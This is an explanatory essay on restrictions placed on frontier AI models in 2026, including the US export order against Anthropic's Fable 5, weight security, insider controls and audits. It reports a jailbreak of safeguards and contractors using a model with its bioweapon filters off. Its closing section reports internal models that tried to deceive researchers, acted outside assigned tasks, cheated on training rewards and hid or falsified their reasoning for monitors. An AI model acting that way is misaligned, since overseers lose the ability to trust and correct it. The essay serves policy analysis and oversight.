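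Andy Konwinski's criticism would apply even if the limit had been visible from the start, because he mainly objects to Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". He accepts that many people at the leading companies are thoughtful, but says good intentions are not a system of government. He also thinks safety depends on many researchers being able to find and correct mistakes, which they cannot do if a few companies decide who works at the frontier.

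Konwinski has business interests that gain from wide access to the best models. He co-founded the AI search company Perplexity and Databricks, which sells tools for building AI systems, and he invests in start-ups founded by researchers. He is not a neutral spokesman for the public, though that does not make his argument wrong.

In Anthropic's defence, every company has to decide what its own product will do, and refusing to help a competitor does not stop the competitor from working. Opus 4.8 also remained available on the same terms as before. Anthropic has accepted some role for public rules too, proposing in its June 2026 policy framework that developers publish risk test results and a system card for each major release (Anthropic, 2026). Such a rule would help critics discover limits like this one, but it would not give them a say in whether developers impose such limits.

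That defence is strongest when customers can get a comparable model elsewhere. If one company has a clear lead in models that can help build their successors, its refusals start to determine who can keep up. In June 2026, the size of the lead depended on the test. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software engineering problems, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 solved 80% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%. On Terminal-Bench, the two models were less than a percentage point apart.

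## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A day after Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limit visible, the US government issued an order that led the company to withdraw the model. Unlike a company, a government can back its restrictions with criminal penalties. It also doesn't sell the model, so it has no revenue to protect from rivals. But this administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models, which gave it another possible motive.

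### From the executive order to the return of access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

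Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

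According to Anthropic's side, officials told the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June that it had 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

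On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some websites wrongly reported that it had come back on 18 or 19 June. Tech Jacks Solutions corrected its own report after finding that Anthropic still listed both models as suspended on 22 June.

Access returned with conditions, which Anthropic presented as commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It also added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Members of Project Glasswing outside the United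 States still had to wait for Mythos 5.

### How serious the weakness was

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. At least five companies besides Amazon had contacted senior officials.

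Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

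Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic also said that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

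If any widely available model could do the same work, the jailbreak itself added almost no danger. Officials could reasonably reply that they were worried about the model behind the safeguards. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and a small hole in its safeguards might lead to a larger one. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

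Amazon's finding was only weak evidence that such a jailbreak was close. Anthropic had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a minor jailbreak would usually get those requests through first. Anthropic said Amazon's jailbreak had done no more than that. The finding could justify urgent tests, but it was little reason to withdraw the model within hours.

### The case that the order was a punishment

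Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the government had never done to a US business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Sacks had already accused the company of using fear to win regulation that would favour it.

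The digital rights group EFF points out that the administration had repeatedly singled out Anthropic while otherwise cutting AI regulation, including rules on AI-enabled cyberattacks. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials answered that no other model matched Mythos. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. His reaction shows hostility, but he would probably have been just as pleased if other officials had issued the order for security reasons.

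The legal basis also fits poorly with the stated danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from specific countries but applied it to all foreign nationals. He did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The US government had not traditionally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still considered the order's legal framework plausible, unlike the supply-chain label's.

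Other evidence makes punishment a less likely motive. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from its troubles. The NSA had also been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The agency had lost trust in Anthropic after the company added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. This suggests that Amazon's complaint gave officials an occasion to impose controls that some of them already wanted for security reasons.

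Officials who wanted to force Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's demands could have made that a condition of lifting the order, but none of the four published commitments mentions autonomous weapons or surveillance. The order may still have been meant to teach AI companies to obey the government more generally. One person familiar with events told Axios that it created "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House.

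### GPT-5.6 and the wider release of Mythos

If the government was punishing Anthropic, it had little reason to restrict OpenAI, a company it got on well with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. About a week later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. An official had said on 13 June that any model at that level would have to go through the administration, so the government applied a standard it had already described.

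OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process kept the best tools from defenders and others, and said it should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

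Security therefore explains well why the government restricted both companies' models, but less well why it treated Anthropic more harshly. Officials gave OpenAI a request and time to plan, but they gave Anthropic an ultimatum and threatened it with prosecution. Part of the difference arose because Fable 5 was already on sale, so officials could not just ask for a delay. They also say that Anthropic had refused a request first. An official told Axios they had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, which conflicts with Anthropic's account of a sudden ultimatum. The earlier feud probably made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic's reassurances, even if it was not their reason for acting.

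The government had also intervened in April, when Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to worries about security and computing capacity. Officials feared that more users would leave less capacity for the government's own work, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the website Circlo. If so, the government was partly trying to protect its own access by limiting that of others, which is closer to control-seeking than anything in the official case against Fable 5. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint", but the company's warnings of very high demand for Fable 5 in June make this less convincing.

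### How the three restrictions score

| Feature | Mythos expansion, April | Export control order, June | GPT-5.6 preview, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope that fits the hazard | Unclear | Poor, since it went by nationality | Partly, since it also held back two weaker versions |
| Disclosure to those affected | Through press leaks | By Anthropic, within hours | By OpenAI, at the start |
| Exit condition | None published | "Until further notice"; Sacks later named a repair | An aim of a few weeks |
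| Published criteria | None | None | None |
| Outside review | None announced | None beforehand; Congress and a lawsuit afterwards | Tests by CAISI, a government body |
| Self-application | No | No | No |
| Independent holders | None added | None added, though rivals kept their own models | None added |

Nationality was a poor test of who might misuse the models. The order would have stopped a French hospital from using them to repair its software, but not an American criminal from using them to attack it. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries. Rozenshtein added that such controls could exclude the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the government addressed this on 26 June by exempting the company's foreign staff from the licence for Mythos 5.

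However, the poor fit is only weak evidence about motive, because officials could use export law within hours, and that law is built around foreign countries and foreign nationals. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He allows that it may have reflected either a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response.

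An emergency can also be an innocent reason for the short notice and lack of written detail. Both would have been harder to excuse if the order had continued for months without an explanation. The government did not publish its reasons, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. But Tom's Hardware reports that the day after the order took effect, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. The government then did roughly that.

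A government faces some checks that a private company does not. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them to the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June a legal technology company sued, arguing among other things that using a model over the internet is not an export. Access returned eight days later. Ending an order quickly is good for users, but it can also mean that the government never has to defend its reasons before a judge.

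### Leicht's ratchet

Anton Leicht, who had warned in May that a restriction can come to serve new motives, thinks such episodes follow a pattern in which officials impose a drastic restriction, soften it after protests, and keep some of their new influence. In *Locked Down*, he writes that the government's moves "often get half-reverted" but that "something usually sticks". He thinks each official is reacting to a real danger, not plotting, but that together their decisions move control of AI towards the government.

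The interventions of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Officials stopped opposing wider access to Mythos and approved a list of 111 organisations, more than Anthropic had first proposed to add. But they now had a say over who was on it. The public got GPT-5.6 after a short delay, while OpenAI began working with the government on a repeatable process for later releases. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back, but the company had promised officials early access to future models. Before the executive order, opponents had cut the government's preview from 90 days to 30 but had not removed it.

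Some of what remained predated the export controls, though. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and the executive order came ten days before the controls. Public access also recovered fully, even though the government's role in deciding who gets access grew. In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company had chosen the same division itself in June.

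The claim that "something usually sticks" is also hard to disprove, because almost any political conflict has some lasting effect. A stronger version is that each episode makes the next restriction easier. Early access could do that, because officials who see a model before its release can ask for more time to evaluate it, and the public will protest less about losing a model it has never used. Leicht expects this kind of quiet delay to replace open bans.

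Past cases partly support him. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely dismantled the controls by 2000, because the knowledge had spread through publications and open-source software. It also stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. A closed AI model is more like GPS because its provider can switch it off. Once people have downloaded an open model, controlling it is more like controlling encryption, so Leicht's ratchet should work less well for open models.

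If he is right, the quick end of an order is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an outsider sees a 20% chance that an order is control-seeking, and that 80% of safety-led orders would end within three weeks. If lifting the order meant giving up everything the government had gained, perhaps 10% of control-seeking orders would end that soon, and a quick end would lower the outsider's estimate from 20% to 3%. If the government could lift the order and keep early access to future models, perhaps 60% of control-seeking orders would end that soon, and the estimate would fall only to 16%. Anthropic's commitments put the June order closer to the second case.

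### Thresholds that outsiders cannot see

The executive order makes later restrictions harder to judge because both the test of hacking ability and the threshold for a covered model are classified. Security is a plausible reason for the secrecy. Publishing a detailed test could show an adversary which attacks the government fears most and let a developer train a model to score below the threshold.

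But without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot check whether a restriction fits the hazard. They also cannot tell whether officials treat similar models alike, which was the most useful comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. An administration could set the threshold just below a critic's model and just above an ally's, and the public would see only that one company's model was covered and the other's was not.

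Secrecy also makes a lack of published criteria a weaker warning sign. In the earlier illustration, this lack had a likelihood ratio of 2. If secrecy rules mean that 90% of safety-led restrictions lack published criteria, compared with 95% of control-seeking ones, the ratio falls to 1.06, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the missing criteria. Leicht adds that secrecy tends to reinforce itself, because intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the information needed to make the next decision.

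The government has kept more hidden than the order requires. By early August officials had finished the voluntary framework that tells developers how to take part. The order had not classified the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it. In *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026), an official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. In *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), people briefed on White House meetings said the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Because no secrecy rule required this decision, the missing details are better evidence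 that the government wants discretion than the classified threshold is.

Governments can test models under more open rules. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, a published law that lets the EU's AI Office demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and bring in independent experts. A government could also keep its test secret from the public but let outsiders with security clearance check whether it applied the same standard to every company. The four House members proposed a version of this to Lutnick, a classified meeting for their colleagues if necessary.

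## Weight security: protection that also limits who can check

AI companies have much the same reason to hide how they guard their weights as the US government has to classify its test of hacking ability, since a full description would help the people they want to keep out. But weight security, unlike the other restrictions, need not take the model away from anyone. A customer who sends questions to a company's servers never handles the weights, and would not notice if the company halved the number of employees able to copy them. The change would affect who inside the company can use the model without safeguards, and how many of their colleagues would know if they did.

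### RAND's five levels

Weight security is usually measured against five levels defined by RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The levels are based on which attackers a company could expect to stop, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it asks of people inside |
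|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access they need |
| 2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, and the company logs sensitive access |
| 3 | Organised crime and insiders | Several people must approve sensitive access, and fewer people have it |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Details of the security system are themselves secret |
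| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Everyone works under supervision, mostly on an isolated network |

RAND offered the levels as a guide, not a standard for certifying companies. In 2024 it thought that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

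They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested easing the conflict with software that lets researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy it. The same approach could help prevent abuse, because many people can be allowed to see how the company uses the model even if security requires that only a few can copy the weights.

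At level 5, a company could start to lose customers because of weight security. RAND said that more research was needed before a model on public sale could meet that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It describes a network with no outside connections, for training and internal use. It is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would increasingly be worth more in its own laboratories than on sale. Such a company could have a sound security reason to keep its model on a closed network, even though this would also give it exclusive access. At lower levels, a company that turned customers away to protect its weights would need to explain why it could not serve them from its own computers.

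### What Anthropic promises, and what companies reveal

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level unilaterally, arguing that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped an earlier promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place, but did not weaken any existing protections.

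The policy treats insiders the same way. Anthropic recommends that the industry place controls on everyone "up to and including the company’s CEO", so that even a malicious insider with the most access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan, which does not mention the chief executive, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. A company that wanted its chief executive unchecked would have had little reason to raise the subject, but Anthropic also gives up little by making a recommendation it does not have to follow.

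Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives some idea of its progress. The company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but does not give itself a RAND level. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but had put off the matching physical security. *Previous goals* (2026) records that the deadline for this project had slipped from May to September. The company hopes to have its central records in place by January 2027 and to finish most of a long list of security improvements by July.

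OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head both contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, but their involvement does not show how secure either company is. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker could give only a personal estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere".

### Controls that bind the people in charge

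RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, and it requires a senior executive to be among those who approve any full copy of the weights. In their 2025 coup report for Forethought, Davidson and his co-authors consider senior executives the most serious threat, because they may already have wide permissions or be able to demand them. They therefore want security that holds against executives too.

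The coup report suggests that a company could require several people's approval before anyone uses a model without guardrails, or allow such use only through a system that logs and monitors it. A company could also avoid training such a model. Separate teams should handle different stages of development, so that no one person can plant a hidden loyalty in a model. The company should also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, which would reveal any later tampering. Anthropic's new prototype for checking that answers come from a particular set of weights could serve a similar purpose. Neither method would expose a loyalty trained into the model beforehand.

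Fine-tuning leaves a gap in these controls. Researchers do it routinely, and any further training could produce a model that ignores its original rules. Davidson and his co-authors admit they do not have a full solution.

Controls of this kind can make a coup harder because a plotter would need accomplices, and they do so without giving any outsider access. A developer that adopts them is also applying restrictions to itself.

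Secrecy can have the opposite effect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers how to protect the techniques that make AI better, which are harder to guard than weights because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. The obvious defence is to limit what colleagues tell one another, but a researcher who doesn't know what another team is building cannot notice if it is improper. A security office could also easily treat whistleblowing as a leak. At level 4, RAND would have companies put preventing leaks ahead of their other goals, and the draft standard for level 5 restricts some staff even after they leave.

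Forethought therefore recommends protection from retaliation and secure channels for reporting abuse. Anthropic's policy provides some of this. At least 200 employees receive its unredacted risk reports, staff can complain anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer who runs the policy. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, although the board gets a quarterly update on all complaints.

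### Two companies with the same locks

Imagine two companies, A and B, that are equally well protected against outsiders. Both keep their weights on a few guarded servers, and both have hired professional hackers who tried to break in and failed. Each has a version of its best model that never refuses a request.

At company A, anyone who wants to use that version needs approval from two people in different departments, neither of whom works for the person asking. The system logs everything the user does, and a team that reports to the board reads the logs. The chief executive has to follow the same steps. Company B has the same written rules, but its chief executive can order the head of security to open the model and turn off the logging.

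A RAND level might not show the difference, since company B could apply every rule strictly to everyone except one person. Certification under the draft standard would not necessarily help either, because the standard lets a company's own chief security officer approve its secure sites. At company B, that officer takes orders from the person it is most important to restrict.

| Who is looking | What they can see | Whether they could tell A from B |
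|---|---|---|
| Customers | The model's answers and public statements | No |
| Hired hackers | Whether an outsider can get in | Only if the company also asks them to test its executives' access |
| Most employees | The written rules | Rarely |
| The people who approve requests | The requests sent to them | Not if the chief executive goes round them |
| Engineers who run the access system | Who can do what, and who can turn off the logs | Yes |
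| Legislators | Whatever the company tells them | Only if it answers fully |
| Auditors with full access | Permissions, logs and staff | Yes, at the time of the audit |

The engineers can see the most, but there may be only a few of them, and the chief executive can usually promote or fire them. Legislators are more independent but have less information. In a 2026 letter about security incidents, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether there had been any incidents beyond the three it had disclosed.

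An auditor could test the two companies by asking each chief executive to try alone to open the unrestricted model. Forethought proposes a broader exercise in which a team tries to get unauthorised access under realistic conditions. The auditor could also compare the logs with separate records of computing time, because an unlogged session would still use computing time.

A company can also lose control of how people use a model without losing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it learned of it from an outside tip. Nobody took any weights,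 so a security review that looked only for weight theft would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring of how staff use AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company is building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". Such controls would benefit either imaginary company but would not stop company B's chief executive from turning them off on purpose.

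Company B's override does not prove a bad motive. A founder may have kept it for emergencies, or nobody may have removed permissions that made sense when the company had ten employees. But even if the override exists for innocent reasons, the next chief executive would inherit it intact.

### The case for publishing the weights

Publishing the weights would stop company B's chief executive from having the model to himself, because everyone who downloaded them would have their own copy.

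Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open weights can also make AI less safe. If people have no supervised alternative, they turn to unapproved tools, foreign suppliers or smuggled hardware, and regulators see less of what they do. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

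Restrictions especially hurt countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, and centres in only 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. People elsewhere can download a small open model and adapt it on ordinary machines. Without open models, they may have to send their data to a foreign company.

Keeping weights private doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold.

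Most of this evidence is indirect. The smuggling case and the survey show that people evade restrictions on chips and office software. They don't show that withholding a frontier model's weights causes more harm than publishing them. The fine-tuning example is more relevant, but a company can monitor or close its own service, which it can't do once people have the weights. Gomes accepts that openness gives countries independence but also lets users strip out safeguards. He proposes building checks into AI chips and creating an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Older chips would lack those checks, and the system would have to work on a very large scale.

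The main reply was that nobody can recall published weights, which was also one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its own servers. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it is too late to reverse them. RAND points out that securing particular copies no longer has any value once the weights are published.

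A company that wrongly withholds weights this year can publish them next year, but it can't undo a release. That is a reason to wait while the hazard is uncertain, but not to wait forever, because the delay harms people who have no good alternative. Some of that harm is avoidable. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send their analyses to run on the developer's machines, and that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow. Researchers would then learn more about the model but still depend on the company to keep the service running.

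Because publishing weights cannot be undone, it is also a strong safeguard against exclusive control. But a refusal to publish, like other restrictions on dangerous models, provides little evidence about motive.

### What a confidential audit can add

Outsiders would like to know how a company controls the weights it keeps private, but a full account would show attackers where the defences are and whom to target. Partly for this reason, Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap. It gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. RAND would treat such secrecy as part of good security from level 4 upwards.

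Missing public detail is therefore weak evidence of control-seeking, as it was with the government's classified threshold. If a company doesn't say whether its chief executive can bypass the controls, the estimated probability that it is seeking control rises from 5% to only 5.3%, using the same invented figures.

Suppose an auditor then checks in private. Perhaps 40% of safety-led companies have such a bypass, mostly through haste or habit, compared with 90% of control-seeking ones. Finding a bypass would raise the estimate to about 11%, and confirming that there was none would lower it to about 0.9%. But if the auditor would miss half of all bypasses, a clean report would lower it only to 3.7%. Outsiders can learn much more from a confidential audit than from a company's silence if the auditor can look deeply enough.

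METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can see confidential material and still criticise a company. Anthropic (2025) let METR and its own technical staff read everything it had removed from a public risk report. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was less favourable, saying that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

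These reviews do not settle the question about company B. METR (2026) also examined an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, but Anthropic had limited that report to harm caused largely by the model's own actions and left out deliberate harm by people. A favourable review would therefore not have shown whether an executive could misuse the model. A reviewer who mainly reads a company's report and asks questions may also miss a permission that someone inspecting the access system would find.

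Anthropic's rules for future reviews are strong in some respects. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve them, and the company may not withhold information from them just to reduce the risk of a leak. But a full outside review is required only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information, and Anthropic decides whether a model has that ability. The trust can request a review at other times. About once a year, another outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked.

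A thorough audit can go out of date the next day if an executive demands a new permission. Anthropic has promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, where they could notice such changes. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this work. Evaluators who stay for months may grow too close to the people they watch, so who pays them and who can remove them will matter.

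The auditors could publish only whether any one person, including the chief executive, can use an unrestricted model without approval or a record. That answer would help attackers far less than a plan of the defences would. A company has good reason to keep the plan secret, but much less reason to stop an auditor from publishing the answer.

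## Autumn 2026: models kept inside the companies

Who inside a company can use its best model matters most when nobody outside can use it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back new models, and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic came to doubt that their companies could safely release their strongest ones. Outsiders trying to judge why the companies held these models back have even less evidence than they had with Mythos Preview, which about 50 organisations were using and a government institute had tested.

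### What each company withheld

On 28 September OpenAI said it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had planned an October launch and expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, though, the model failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers and act outside its assigned tasks.

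Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, wanted independent oversight so that such decisions would not rely solely on a company's voluntary process.

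Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public "for now" (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A very limited group of testers got it first, to work on cyber defence. According to Schenck (*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), Google would extend access to AI Ultra subscribers once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. Kanchwala (*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*) noted that a general launch had no confirmed date. That launch came after 13 days, when Kavukcuoglu (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

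On its first day, the Argon restriction looked much like the one on Mythos Preview: defenders got access first, and there was a loose condition in place of an end date. The restriction ended within two weeks, so the missing date was not a warning sign in this case. But the quick ending is only modest evidence of good faith, because Schenck described Argon's test scores as highly competitive, which suggests that Google had no long lead to give up.

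Anthropic made its announcement on 30 November in an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposed rules for the whole industry and described steps the company was already taking on its own.

| Decision | Who goes without | Stated reason | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Everyone outside OpenAI | It fell short of the company's safety standard | No date |
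| Google limits Gemini 4 Argon | Everyone except a small group of testers | To make sure the model was robust | 13 October |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | The public | Its misuse filters are not good enough for more capable models | When the filters improve |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Everyone, including Anthropic | To improve weight security and alignment | January at the earliest, after at least six weeks |
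| Anthropic waits before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic's own researchers | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI | 14 days after training |

The pause in releases and the training delay are separate, though some headlines treated them as one. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a model that does not exist yet. The pause in general release covers models Anthropic has or soon will have, and has no end date. As worded, it still allows the company to give those models to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview.

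### The debate among employees

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

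Part of the worry is about reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning those rewards by cheating, which can include getting round safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false account of it for whoever is monitoring them.

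Anonymous sources can show that a debate is under way, but not how many of their colleagues agree with them. Worried employees also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. Neither company has announced that it will keep its best models to itself permanently. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

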